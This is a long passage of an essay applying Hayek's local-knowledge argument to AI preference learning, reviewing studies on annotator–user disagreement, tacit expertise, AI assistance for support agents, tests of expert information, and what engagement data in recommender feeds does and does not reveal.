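The annotators who compared the necklace answers all saw the same text, and none of them knew whom the necklace was for. Since the asker's circumstances were unknown to all of them, any disagreement must have come from differences among the annotators themselves. If the woman with the broken oven had not mentioned it, four annotators might all have chosen the baked pasta, not knowing that she couldn't bake it.

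On this Hayekian reading, disagreement among annotators is a poor measure of missing local knowledge, and annotators can agree fully while still lacking it. If the reading is right, annotators should agree with one another more than with the person who asked, which can be tested.

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators agreed with each other more than with the users whose conversations they rated. The researchers ran an assistant that guided Amazon Alexa users through recipes and household repairs, and some users rated their conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers picked 100 of these conversations, 20 at each rating, and asked three annotators to rate the transcripts from the user's point of view. After they grouped the ratings into positive and negative, the correlation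 was 0.70 among the annotators and 0.24 between the annotators and the users. The annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the users 61% of the time.

The researchers attribute the gap to stricter standards, since the annotators gave an average rating of 2.7 and the users 3.4. But 3.4 is the users' average for all rated conversations. The sample had 20 conversations at each rating, so the users' average in it was 3.0, and the annotators were only slightly stricter. If stricter standards were the only difference, the annotators would have disliked everything the users disliked and a few more conversations. Agreement would then fall to 61% only if they rated nearly 80% of the conversations 1 or 2, which is impossible with an average of 2.7.

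A more serious objection is that the users may have been careless. Nobody asked them to rate the same conversation twice, so their consistency can't be checked, and someone with flour on their hands may say any number to end the exchange. Random ratings would lower users' agreement with the annotators even if the users knew nothing the annotators didn't. The study shows that a panel can be consistent and still predict users' ratings poorly, but not how much of the disagreement came from what users knew and how much from careless answers.

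In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues also told outside annotators to rate conversations as if they were the user. The correlation between the user's preference rating and the annotators' average was 0.14 in 50 conversations about an emotional experience in the user's life, and 0.35 in 46 conversations about general topics such as the piano. The difference is in the direction Hayek would have expected, but the samples are too small to establish it. The annotators also agreed little with one another, so noise in their ratings probably explains part of the low correlations.

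Sharing a writer's background helps annotators only a little in identifying the writer's emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions they had expressed. Outside annotators then labelled the same posts and were scored against the writers' labels from 0 to 1, losing marks for both missed and wrongly added emotions. They averaged 0.32 when they matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 when they differed on at least two of these. Language models scored 0.40.

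Reading emotions is a different task from predicting preferences, but the result counts against the simple Hayekian view that people must understand one another better than a central model does. Similarly, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that people and language models were about equally accurate at predicting how someone else would answer opinion questions. The advantage Hayek described belongs to the person whose preferences are being predicted, and a stranger hired to judge on that person's behalf does not have it.

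### Adding the missing facts

A cleaner test keeps the answer and the judge the same and changes only what the judge knows about the person asking. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) did this for advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have heavy debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. A language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated how safe the advice was from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the client in the profile.

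Without a client profile, the advice scored about 5, or "safe". It scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, so the rating without a profile was if anything too cautious for them. For clients with high vulnerability, the same advice scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". This drop appeared for all three chatbots in both subjects. The judge's values and standards had not changed, so the client's circumstances probably explain the drop. Judges without the profile could all have agreed on a 5 and still been wrong about the clients most at risk.

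The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because the clients were imaginary and the judge was a model whose ratings the researchers had not checked against a large set of expert judgments. A profile full of debts and illnesses may also lead a model to rate the danger higher than a real adviser would.

Users can supply some of these facts themselves. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five details about the client to the question before the chatbot answered it. They chose either the details that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set fully closed the gap between the ratings with and without a profile. The client could easily have stated most of the missing facts, such as income and health, so tacit knowledge was not the main obstacle. But few people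 would think to include so many in one question.

A company can also learn from users' own reactions instead of using annotators. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict whether users of a Chinese AI assistant had reacted well or badly to 2,000 answers. The reactions were evenly split, so guessing would be right half the time. The best of 26 general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time but recognised only 61.5% of the bad reactions. A smaller model trained on about 17,000 real user reactions was right 77.2% of the time and recognised 72.4% of the bad ones.

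Some of the knowledge that annotators lack therefore reaches the centre through users' feedback, even when nobody states it. Asking a model to infer a profile of the user from the conversation before judging the answer also raised accuracy, by about 4.5 percentage points on average across five models. It isn't clear how much of the remaining error comes from unknown circumstances and how much from users who react inconsistently. Explicit feedback is also rare. Hong and colleagues found only 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions. They had to infer most other negative reactions from behaviour such as repeating a question, which can have several explanations.

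The assistant could instead ask about the missing circumstances before answering, but common chatbot tests discourage this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that language models used as judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, and mark down chatbots for asking what an unclear request means. A chatbot that responded to the necklace question by asking who the gift was for could score lower than one that guessed.

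## Whether knowledge people cannot state can be learned from examples

Someone buying a necklace as a gift can usually tell a chatbot who it is for. Many buyers can't explain what would make a necklace suit that person, but they can tell when they see one. Asking more questions won't bring out this knowledge, but the buyer's choices may reveal it, and a model can learn from those choices without an explanation.

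### What makes knowledge tacit

Polanyi remarked that we can know more than we can tell. Even so, tacit knowledge affects what people do, so an observer can sometimes learn it by watching them.

One person may be able to state what another knows only by practice. In 1985, the Japanese company Matsushita began developing a home bread-making machine but had trouble getting it to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, from the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After a period of imitation and practice, she noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. Engineers then took a year to build a prototype that did the same. Kneading takes bakers years to perfect, but Tanaka could describe the crucial movement in a few words.

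Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, divides tacit knowledge according to what stands in the way of stating it:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could state but happen not to, for instance because nobody has asked.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Scientists may be able to explain it even though cyclists can't.
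- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the sense of what one can properly say in a language. Collins sees no way to make it explicit.

If tacit knowledge is only what people cannot put into words, relational knowledge isn't tacit. The developer who knew that a system kept users' data for 72 hours too long could have said so in a sentence.

Collins thought that physics could fully explain how to ride a bicycle, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use the rules while riding. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that no number of if-then rules could capture such a skill, because rules are discrete while the skill consists of quantities that vary continuously and affect one another. If that is right, programmers can't capture the skill by writing down an expert's rules, but this matters much less for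 a neural network, which learns from examples.

### Unstatable and unrecorded knowledge

Knowledge can be missing from the data whether or not anyone could state it, so there are four possible cases.

| | The records contain it, or traces of it | The records contain no trace of it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can state it** | An allergy that a user has entered in a profile | The oven that broke this morning |
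| **People cannot state it** | How a good support agent calms an angry customer, as shown in saved chats | How dough feels in the hand when it is ready |

Machine learning works well for the bottom left of the table. A model trained on enough saved chats can imitate the agent's judgment even if nobody explains it. The right-hand column is a different problem because it involves hidden context. A model that has only the woman's past recipes cannot account for the broken oven, however good its learning method is.

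Facts that nobody reports can still affect behaviour that the centre records. If the oven stayed broken for a month, the woman would probably stop opening recipes for baked dishes, and a model could learn to suggest something else without representing the oven itself. How much of the right-hand column is really empty therefore depends on how long a circumstance lasts and how much it changes recorded behaviour.

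### Learning what experts cannot explain

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested Polanyi's remark by comparing what expert tutors say with what they do. They used 700 maths tutoring conversations, each ending with a child's mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. For each mistake, the set contains a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. GPT-4o, a language model, read examples of both and wrote a list of steps for responding to mistakes. The researchers compared this list with a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

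People with no experience of tutoring maths then read one of the guides and responded to five students' mistakes, with about 90 people in each group. Those who read the guide drawn from the experts' replies came closer to the experts' scores than those who read the guide based on interviews. GPT-4o also wrote better answers with the guide drawn from replies. So the experts' replies contained something useful that the experts had left out of their interviews.

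The scores measured whether a reply was useful, caring and human-sounding, but not whether any child learned to multiply. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and a model might favour advice that a model wrote, although the researchers compared its scores on 40 replies with those of experienced tutors. Still, the result fits the story of the bread machine. The successful guide consisted of ordinary sentences, so the experts' knowledge could be put into words, even though the experts had not managed to do so themselves.

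The best evidence from a real workplace comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and served small businesses in the United States. Good agents do things that are hard to write into a manual, such as judging when to ask another question and how to calm someone down. The best ones ask more questions before they offer a solution, which saves time later.

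The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant's developers had trained it further on past chats, labelled by whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore.

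Agents received the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in the work of agents who had it with changes over the same months among agents who did not. On average, agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour, up 0.3 from about two. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Managers decided who got access first, but adjusting for this did not shrink the estimated gain.

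One would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who would gain nothing from advice to do what they already did. Two further findings support this explanation. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, though breakdowns were rare and the estimates are rough. The weaker agents' messages also became more like the stronger agents' messages, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means the same content.

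Some of the gain may not come from tacit skill. The assistant also found documents, which contain explicit knowledge, and made agents' English more fluent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their comparison of messages only suggestive. But the assistant ran on a language model that is now several generations old, so a current model could probably pass on more tacit skill than the study found.

The most important feature of the study for Hayek's argument is that customers typed into the chat what had just gone wrong in their businesses, so the assistant could combine this fresh information with skill learned from old chats. The study is therefore strong evidence that a central model can learn what skilled people cannot explain, but it does not show that the model can do without what the person on the spot knows.

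In a later experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents worked faster and customers rated them more highly, but customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days. This suggests that novices may pick up an expert's manner from a model more easily than the expert's ability to solve the problem.

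At Alibaba the weakest agents again gained the most, while the best agents got lower ratings and more repeat contacts. The best agents used the assistant's suggestions less than others did, and Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted the way they handled several chats at once. Their worse results therefore may not mean that they knew something the assistant didn't.

### A test for what an expert adds

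Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for whether an expert has information that a model lacks. It checks whether the expert's judgment still helps to predict the outcome once the model's inputs are known. Comparing the expert's accuracy with the model's cannot show whether the expert has such information, because the expert may have it and use it badly.

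They write *Y* for the outcome, *X* for the inputs a model can use, *Ŷ* for the expert's judgment, and *U* for anything the expert knows that is not in *X*. The hypothesis to reject, known as the null hypothesis, is that the expert adds nothing:

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

In words, among cases with the same *X*, the expert's judgment and the outcome are unrelated.

In their example, *Y* = *X* + *U* + noise. The model is given only *X* and predicts *X*. The expert sees both *X* and *U* but uses only their signs, adding +1 for each positive value and −1 for each negative one. Suppose *X* is 8 or −8, *U* is 1 or −1, and there is no noise. When *X* is 8, the outcome is 9 or 7. The model predicts 8, so it is off by 1 either way. The expert says 2 when the outcome is 9 and 0 when it is 7, and is off by 7 both times.

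The expert forecasts far less accurately than the model, yet anyone who knew both *X* and the expert's answer could work out the outcome exactly. A different expert who looked only at *X*, and whose answers varied from case to case for no good reason, would also forecast less accurately than the model, but those answers would not improve the model's forecasts.

Alur and colleagues tell such experts apart by swapping their judgments between matching cases. Take two cases in which *X* is 8, one with outcome 9 and the other with outcome 7. The well-informed expert said 2 and 0, so the squared errors are 49 and 49, or 98 in total. Swapping the answers changes the errors to 81 and 25, or 106 in total, so as a pair the answers fitted better before the swap. For an expert who has no information beyond *X*, a swap is as likely to reduce the error as to increase it.

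With real data, the test goes through these steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same inputs, or inputs as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgments.
3. Calculate the expert's total error in the resulting data.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count how often the shuffled judgments have a lower error than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

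If this almost never happens, the expert was probably using something outside the inputs. The method doesn't require a theory of how the expert thinks or a particular model to compare with. When the inputs in a pair only nearly match, it does assume that the expert would treat such similar cases in much the same way.

### What emergency doctors knew

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time.

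| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score arguably worked better than the doctors' judgment. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have missed slightly more of the serious cases than the doctors did, but would have spared many other patients a hospital stay. The rule in the last row gives the most correct decisions, but it misses a quarter of the patients who needed care, which few doctors would accept.

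The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions did not change how many were correct, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. That left 44 pairs in which one patient was admitted, the other was sent home, and only one of them turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs. An expert with no information beyond the nine inputs would get about 22 right, so chance is a very poor explanation.

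No model that uses only those nine inputs could have made these distinctions. But the result doesn't show that the doctors' extra knowledge was tacit. The score ignores blood thinners, for instance, which make severe bleeding more likely, and a doctor can ask whether a patient takes them. The doctors may also have noticed something in a patient's appearance that they could not have described. The test would have the same result in either case.

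A second version of the test groups patients for whom the model makes the same prediction, even if their inputs differ. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reports that the doctors' decisions also carried information within groups of patients with the same risk score. This result has more possible explanations. The paper notes that the expert may have information the model lacks, may be using a rule that this type of model cannot express, or both.

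Running both versions could therefore help separate unrecorded facts from skill that a model has failed to learn. If an expert improves on the model's predictions but cannot tell apart cases with identical inputs, the model is probably at fault, and a better one could catch up. If the expert can tell such cases apart, the centre needs new kinds of data.

### Testing a person's own choices

The same method could show whether people have knowledge about what they want that a preference model lacks. *X* would be all the information the model has about the person and the options, and *Ŷ* would be the person's own choice. Because *Ŷ* is already the choice, *Y* has to be a later outcome that the person could have been wrong about, such as whether the woman cooks the recipe again, whether the buyer returns the necklace, or how satisfied either of them is after a week.

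People's choices also affect what happens to them, a limitation Alur and colleagues acknowledge in their method. If someone chooses soup over pasta, researchers can't observe how much they would have liked the pasta. They could get around this by asking everyone to choose between the two dishes and then assigning one at random. They would then pair people with identical records who received the same dish, and swap their choices as before. If, in the pairs given soup, people who had chosen it liked it more than people who had chosen pasta, their choices would contain information missing from the records.

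Disappointment could produce the same result, since someone who asked for pasta may give a low rating to any soup. Asking for the choice well in advance, among many other questions, would help, as would using a later action, such as cooking the dish again, instead of a rating.

Suppose the woman with the broken oven took part and her choice passed the test. It might have passed only because she knew about the oven. To find out whether tacit knowledge played a role, the researchers could ask her to explain her choice, add the explanation to *X*, and run the test again. If her choice no longer predicted the outcome, the records had lacked facts she could state. If it still did, either she had left something out or part of what she knew was tacit.

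Passing the test wouldn't show that people should always decide for themselves, just as the doctors' result doesn't show that hospitals should discard the score. Failing it wouldn't be conclusive, because a test with a small sample can miss knowledge people really have. Even the doctors' result, based on only 100 pairs of patients, fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

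The greatest practical difficulty is finding people who match. A risk score has nine inputs, but a preference model may use thousands, and almost no two people have the same history. Researchers would usually have to pair people for whom the model makes the same prediction, but then they could not be sure whether a person's advantage came from private facts or from a weak model.

### A permanent barrier or a shortage of examples

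The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that rules cannot capture human know-how. Collins similarly argued in 1990 that expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists, could not hold knowledge embedded in social practice. In 2018 he extended the argument to deep learning, which he thought lacked social understanding. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) follows the dispute into the age of language models. Budding argued in 2025 that these models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Davies's definition concerns how a system is organised internally, and he had denied that neural networks meet it. For value learning, it matters whether the model judges new cases as the person would, not how it is organised internally.

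Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, offer the best current case for a barrier to such learning. They revisit a 2014 study in which physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves. The physicists relied mostly on a sense of the field they had developed by talking to one another in small, closed groups. A language model trained only on published work has no access to these conversations.

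This is a good reason to distrust such a model's opinion of a new physics paper, but it mostly concerns what the model has access to. The conversations belong in the right-hand column of the table because nobody recorded them. The physicists could have done so, though a recording would go out of date as they went on talking. Collins and Thorne also attribute much of the apparent progress of language models to people writing down and formalising more of what they say to each other. If they are right, models improve as the supply of examples grows, which is what we would expect if the only problem were a shortage of examples.

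Claims of a permanent barrier also have a poor record. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, a short note that defends the barrier, concedes that it may be a "god of the gaps", because data and algorithms keep succeeding in fields that once seemed irreducibly tacit. Past failures don't prove that the next claim will fail, but they suggest that anyone who makes one should name a judgment that models will keep getting wrong however many examples they see, and show that the errors aren't due to a fact missing from the inputs.

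Employers have been collecting such examples for a long time. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto American factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to extract what workers had "almost unconsciously learnt" (The Straits Times, *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, 2026). Office software now collects such knowledge as a by-product. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a support worker who replaces an assistant's unsuitable reply with one that grants an exception to a customer in hardship. The system stores both versions as a comparison for training, and a later assistant may make the exception itself without the worker ever having to explain when an exception is right.

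A shortage of examples can be hard to fix, however. Ekelhart and colleagues note that workers who expect an employer to use their knowledge against them start withholding it. The support assistant in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues made no suggestions on topics for which it had too few past chats. The top agents increasingly followed its advice, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work, and the researchers worry that future versions will have fewer original answers to learn from.

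Personal taste is harder to learn than a job skill, because fewer people can supply the examples. Thousands of agents did much the same work, so their three million chats could all contribute to one shared skill, and the company could see which chats had solved the problem. But only the woman can show how much novelty her own children will tolerate, one dinner a day, and the record of what she cooked doesn't show which dinners went well. A model can also learn from similar families, but how well that works depends on how similar they are.

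## What recorded behaviour in recommender systems reveals

A streaming service's records show what people watched but rarely whether they were glad they did, which is the same problem the chatbot has with family dinners. Such records are still very useful, and recommender systems are the largest working example of learning preferences centrally from them.

### Gains from personalised ranking

Netflix has published unusually detailed estimates of how its recommendations affect engagement. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. They estimated that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it returned to the kind of method it used ten years earlier.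 Recommending by popularity alone would therefore achieve only a quarter of the current system's gain over random choice.

These figures come from a model, and all the researchers worked for Netflix. But the researchers also tested the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly varied the prominence of particular kinds of title. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results.

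Much of the benefit of a recommendation depends on knowing the individual. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people are to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already inclined to watch them. Another 42% comes from targeting, because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix picks than it would have on others. The remaining 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

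Hayek's person on the spot, here the viewer, is at a disadvantage when choosing a film on Netflix. Hardly anyone knows all 7,000 titles, so a viewer may never have heard of a film that would suit them exactly. Netflix knows its catalogue and has learned from millions of other viewers which people tend to watch which titles.

That advantage shrinks for titles few people watch. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, but niche titles barely gained. The researchers explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit whenever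 it cannot identify the title a user would like best. Better algorithms need less data to find a match, but there is still too little data on niche titles, and their audiences are too small to change the totals much.

Researchers have found similar gains in activity on social media. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction.

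These are all gains in engagement. Zielnicki and colleagues note that engagement tends to go with satisfaction and keeping a subscription, but they decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit.

### One record, two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare can still make them worse off. Their example is a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it. The host sees the empty bowl and concludes that the guest wants more.

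Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's own. The user goes through a series of posts or videos. Each item has an average value of *v* to the reflective self and takes time that would be worth 1 elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

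On average, then, a visit contains 1/(1 − *q*) items that the reflective self wants, each with a net benefit of *v* − 1. After that come *p*/(1 − *p*) items that it doesn't want, each costing 1. The whole visit is worth

(*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2 and the platform tries two changes to its feed.

| | *q* | *p* | Average items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
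| The original feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Content that stays worthwhile for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Content that is harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from six items to nine, but one nearly doubles the benefit and the other removes most of it. A platform that tested both designs by comparing visit lengths would rate them equally, and a larger test would only make it more confident in that rating.

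If the platform keeps making the third feed harder to stop watching, the average visit grows to ten items, where the benefit reaches zero. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so beyond this point the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". Engagement rises steadily and then collapses, and before the collapse the records look like those of a user who likes the platform more and more.

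The model assumes that the reflective self is the real one, and Rizzo and Whitman would say an outsider cannot know this. An evening of silly videos may be just what a tired person needs. Kleinberg and colleagues think that whether more engagement helps depends on the content, and they don't claim that all tempting content is harmful. Their argument requires only that users sometimes regret their visits and that the length of a visit doesn't show when they do. To find out, a platform needs other evidence, such as what people say when asked.

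### What users say about their feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

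Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Milli and colleagues also found that the algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm.

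Ranking tweets by engagement matched users' preferences reasonably well on most subjects. But users rated the algorithm's selection of political tweets slightly lower than the most recent political tweets, although the algorithm used far more information than a chronological feed does.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, out of about twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed based on what people say they want may therefore show them more of what they already believe. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became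 much less hostile without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

The pool held only twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. Survey answers can also mislead, because people may say what sounds respectable. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over answers for reasons like this. However, people in the study chose to keep many attacks on their opponents, so they did not seem especially concerned with sounding respectable.

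*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, published in August 2026, compares feeds with people's broader values rather than with their opinions of particular posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed.

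The researchers compared how people ranked the values with how often posts expressed them, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. For posts from accounts the participants followed, the average was 0.30, so people had tended to follow accounts that suited their values. The researchers then looked at which of these posts X was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed, and the average was −0.15, meaning the algorithm tended to favour posts expressing values that people ranked lower. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a second study, the Republicans' figure was slightly positive.

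Replies may explain much of the mismatch. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with averages from 0.22 to 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not, averaging −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a reply counted for 27 and every other action for 1, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* that people sometimes engage because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and that platforms take both as a wish for more.

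Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. They also recorded only 961 actions by 149 participants, of which about 65 would have been replies. Valuing something also differs from wanting to read about it. A person who ranks caring first may open X mainly for arguments about security policy. The comparison with followed accounts partly answers this objection, because people had chosen those accounts and the algorithm moved away from the values in them. But people may follow a friend out of politeness and be happy to see fewer of the friend's posts.

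Other research also suggests that the choice of target matters. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users configured feeds around values they had chosen, and the order of posts in those feeds did not correlate with their order in the engagement feed. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed should prioritise. They also judged feeds as a whole, for example by the balance of perspectives. A click or a rating of a single post cannot express that kind of preference.

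### Stated interests and news reading

A list of interests can be a poor guide too. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) used six months of records from a mobile news app to compare the news categories 698 users had selected as interests with the categories of the articles they opened. The category a user opened most often was among their stated interests 77% of the time. Substituting other people's interests, or randomly drawn ones, would have produced a match between 55% and 62% of the time.

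The match was much weaker for each user's three most-read categories. Park divided the number of categories in both lists by the number in either. If someone selects politics, sport and business but mostly opens articles on politics, crime and weather, the lists share one of five categories, which scores 0.2. The average score was 0.23, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 expected by chance.

This low score exaggerates the conflict between what people say and what they read. Someone who selects ten interests cannot score above 0.3, because the other list has at most three categories. Many users had also opened only a few articles, and the average rose to 0.31 among those with at least ten clicks. But the study shows that a list of interests captures someone's main subject better than it captures the variety of what they read. A person may never select "weather" and still open the forecast before a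 wedding. Hayek's point about statistics applies to categories people choose for themselves as well as to those chosen by a planner.

Clicks are a flawed measure of preference here because an article's position on the front page may explain a click as well as the reader's interests do. In Park's data, headline sections accounted for 65% of clicks, while the app's personalised lists contained only 11% of the articles that people opened on days when such a list was available. The records also don't show whether someone saw the list before clicking.

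### Responses to what was on display

A log records people's responses only to the options they were shown. On Netflix, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they will watch it. If a system treats every view as evidence of taste, it may learn from its own earlier recommendations. The titles it recommends get more views, which it then counts as a reason to recommend them again. It gets almost no evidence about whether people would like the films it never displays.

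Engineers can correct for some of this if they know how likely each item was to appear and where, but they cannot recover a response to an item that never appeared. Varying the display at random is more reliable, because differences in taste or in the site's earlier choices then cannot explain the differences in clicks.

The American news site Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same article, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used these tests to see how much a language model can learn from clicks. They took 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates and asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, which headline it would click. It picked the winner 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. After training on the clicks from earlier tests, the same model was right 86.5% of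 the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model without this training, was right 72.1% of the time.

A central record can thus contain a good deal about readers that even a leading model hasn't learned from its training data. The task was easier than an editor's, because the researchers had chosen pairs with a clear winner. When the trained model had to pick the best of all an article's headlines, usually about four, it was right slightly less than half the time. In a separate test on short videos, no model given only the text predicted watch time much better than chance.

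Random display solves the problem of exposure, but a click still doesn't necessarily indicate a preference. For one article, about Batman and post-traumatic stress, 1.20% of visitors clicked a headline that mentioned only an unnamed superhero with a mental illness, while 0.27% clicked one that named both Batman and the condition. The experiment shows that the vaguer headline caused more clicks, but not whether readers preferred it, since some may have clicked only to find out which superhero it was.

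### Clicks intended as messages

People who know that a system is learning from them may change what they do. A user who enjoys an unusual kind of video might like and rewatch those videos more than she otherwise would, so that her feed shows her more of them. Another might avoid a celebrity story she is curious about, to keep similar stories out of her feed. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, cite interviews and a large experiment in which people adjusted their behaviour in this way. In their survey of 100 users, 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people see.

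Users can therefore click to send the system a message, although logs don't distinguish these clicks from ordinary ones. This behaviour can bring the record closer to what the user wants on reflection, because she is choosing a future feed and not just the next video. It can also mislead a system that treats every click as ordinary. If a user watches a video to the end only to train the feed, the watch time overstates how much she enjoyed it.

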